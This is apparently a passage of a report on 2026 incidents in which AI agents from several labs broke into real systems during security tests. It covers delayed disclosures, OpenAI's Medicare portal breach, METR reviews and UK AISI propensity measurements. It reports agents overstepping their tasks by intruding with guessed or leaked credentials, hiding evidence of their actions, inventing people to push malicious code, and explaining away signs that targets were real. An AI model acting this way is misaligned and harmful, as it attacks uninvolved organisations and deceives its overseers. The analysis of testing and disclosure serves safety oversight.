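Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and a spokesperson for Irregular says the company notified all the relevant AI companies in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Meta probably learned of its case through this notification, since it made its statement on 5 August. Press reports connect Meta's case to Irregular's tests but give few other details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* counts Meta among the companies that reported such incidents months after they happened.

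Google was told at about the same time and said nothing publicly. Its Gemini model had been asked to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Gemini got into the real company's service by guessing a password. In two other runs, it got into other companies' systems with credentials it had found in public repositories. Google says Gemini stopped each time once it identified the systems as real.

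Google said it had not disclosed the intrusions because they caused no harm, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). It compared the episode to a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because companies that run such programmes invite people to test their systems and set limits on what they may touch, while Gemini's targets had not agreed to be tested. Jack Cable, who heads the AI security firm Corridor, objected that models were going beyond their limits and carrying out actual cyberattacks, whether or not they did damage.

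A better argument for Google would have been that an announcement in August might not have prevented any further attacks, because Irregular had already warned the other companies and says it has since fixed the fault. But Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had gone public, and Irregular learned of the fault only because Anthropic searched. If OpenAI had applied Google's standard to a less harmful incident, the open connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

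To disclose quickly, Anthropic had used AI agents to search its transcripts, and they missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while collecting material for METR, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened*. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A slower review might have found all four incidents at once, but the first three victims would have been told later.

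### The Medicare portal

The Australian case drew the sharpest government criticism. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual public safeguards, was researching spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal holds aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

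Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the break-in. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later.

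OpenAI attributed the weeks between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese rejected both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. His case is stronger than OpenAI's on the delay. Anthropic contacted the victims three days after identifying its incidents and left the details for later. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August, which would have let the agency close the flaw about a month sooner.

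Using the mailbox is easier to justify, since it exists to receive such reports. The Australian government was also slow after the email arrived. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the breach nine days later, and the public five days after that. Some of that time was spent confirming and fixing the flaw.

Albanese also said that three other health-related government websites might have been affected (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). His government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that policymakers should try enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones for AI.

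### How much each company revealed

OpenAI published the most detailed account of any single attack, a 37-page technical report. On the same day, METR and a second research firm, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. They found that roughly 700 agents had worked together and had often tried to hide evidence of what they had done.

However, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two firms to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. This excludes the warnings in May and June and most of OpenAI's response, the parts that reflect worst on the company. Readers have only OpenAI's account of these parts. METR also had incomplete access to company data.

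In September, Anthropic agreed to broader terms that allow METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees to share confidential information with METR. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. These terms would let METR investigate whether Anthropic missed warnings of its own. Google has announced no comparable investigation. It confirmed the basic facts but did not name the model involved, saying only that it was not the newest.

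Hugging Face is the only company known by name to have suffered a serious break-in during these tests, and it named itself. OpenAI's report calls another affected company "Organization 1". Anthropic declined to identify its victims, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and so did Google. A victim may have good reasons to stay anonymous, since publicity could attract other attackers. But Hugging Face published its own reconstruction, based on more than 17,000 recorded events, so outsiders can compare two accounts of the same attack, which they can't do for the unnamed companies.

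The first accounts also needed corrections. On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, it described the second model as a research prototype it had never intended to release. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists further updates, including OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra was not involved. That statement is accurate but omits that, according to OpenAI's report, a different model from Astra's family regained administrator access to the company's internal service on 19 July, using material left behind by the earlier agents. Anthropic made one dated correction, a trivial one to the name of the test in OpenAI's incident.

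Anthropic made a more important change, to its explanation of the incidents, without calling it a correction. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mostly in how people had set up the tests. By September, its investigation had found two recurring faults in Claude itself, which CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* lists as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. OpenAI had judged its own breach as much a failure of alignment as of security since its August report, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

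OpenAI was much less open about incidents that it considered minor. In early September, Reuters reported that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* adds that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after others had reported it.

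On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a procedure for such cases. Any employee can flag an incident, and safety staff decide whether to investigate and publish. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". OpenAI released six new cases but left out the Medicare break-in, which it had known about for at least five weeks. There was a good reason to wait, since Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before. Still, the episode shows that a list of published incidents can omit the most serious one.

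### What the attacks add to the evidence on capability

The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence because the target was a real company with real defences. The agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Unlike UK AISI's ranges, Hugging Face had people defending it. They caught and contained the attack, but only after the agents had taken data.

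The research prototype did most of the work, but the agents shared tools and stolen credentials, so it is hard to say how much credit each model deserves. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated an important step of the attack, which is much easier than inventing it. The result therefore shows what hundreds of cooperating agents could do over several days, but doesn't show what one copy of Sol could do alone.

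Anthropic's and Google's cases are weaker evidence of the models' skill. Claude mostly got in through weak passwords and systems that required no login, and it did not need to exploit any complex flaw. These methods show only the minimum a model can do, because a model with an easy way in does not need harder methods. The cases are better evidence of how weak the victims' security was. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, and nor had the Australian government, so many real networks are evidently easier to enter undetected than the hardest test ranges.

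Ranking developers by these incidents would be meaningless. OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sealed environment, while Claude and Gemini had an open connection. The targets were also a matter of chance, for example because of a shared company name. The number of known incidents depends on how many tests a company ran and how carefully it searched for incidents afterwards.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

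Most of the tests in the earlier sections measure capability, which is what a model can do when it tries. Testers tell the model to attack and count its successes. Propensity is how often a model does something harmful without being asked. To measure it, testers give the model some other goal, or a goal with limits, and count how often it exceeds what it was asked to do. A highly skilled model may hardly ever do so, while a clumsy one may try constantly and fail.

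The Medicare break-in is better evidence of a model's propensity to attack real systems than the other cases, because the model was given a research task that involved no hacking. In the Irregular tests, the model was told to break into something and, at least at first, had reason to think it was allowed to attack the real target. But one case doesn't show how often a model will do this. Over billions of runs, a model that did it once in a million would still cause thousands of incidents, one of which could lead to a diplomatic dispute.

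UK AISI has more systematic evidence, some of which came from an accident in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models in late July. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

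Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The difference between the two models is much less certain than these percentages suggest, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one long sequence. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally inclined to overstep, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

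A mistake in the instructions also encouraged the behaviour in some runs by leading the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Agents overstepped in some correctly configured runs too, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

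AISI handled its own incident faster than the developers handled theirs. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before making the incident public. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that nobody had been monitoring the runs live.

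On 28 September, UK AISI published results on simulated supply-chain attacks, which put no real system at risk. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the intended target will later install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that an early version of Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and nobody had asked either model to do this.

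It is tempting to conclude that Astra is nearly five times as inclined to break the rules. But a completed attack requires both the inclination and the skill:

share of runs with a completed attack = share in which the model tries × share of attempts that succeed.

A model that tries in 30% of runs and nearly always succeeds gets about the same result as one that tries in 90% and succeeds in a third of those. Astra was roughly twice as successful as Sol on Irregular's set of complete attacks. With the same advantage here, it would still have had to try about twice as often to produce these figures. A larger advantage in skill could explain the whole gap.

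A model's propensity to exceed its instructions also varies with the situation. Sol did so more than the other model in OpenAI's decoy test but less in UK AISI's simulations. The decoys offered a way to cheat on a benchmark, while the simulations offered a route through someone else's software, and a model may have learned to avoid the first without learning to avoid the second. A low rate on one test is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another. For a company deciding whether to run one of these models on its own network, that rate may matter as much as the model's skill, but there are far fewer published measurements of it.
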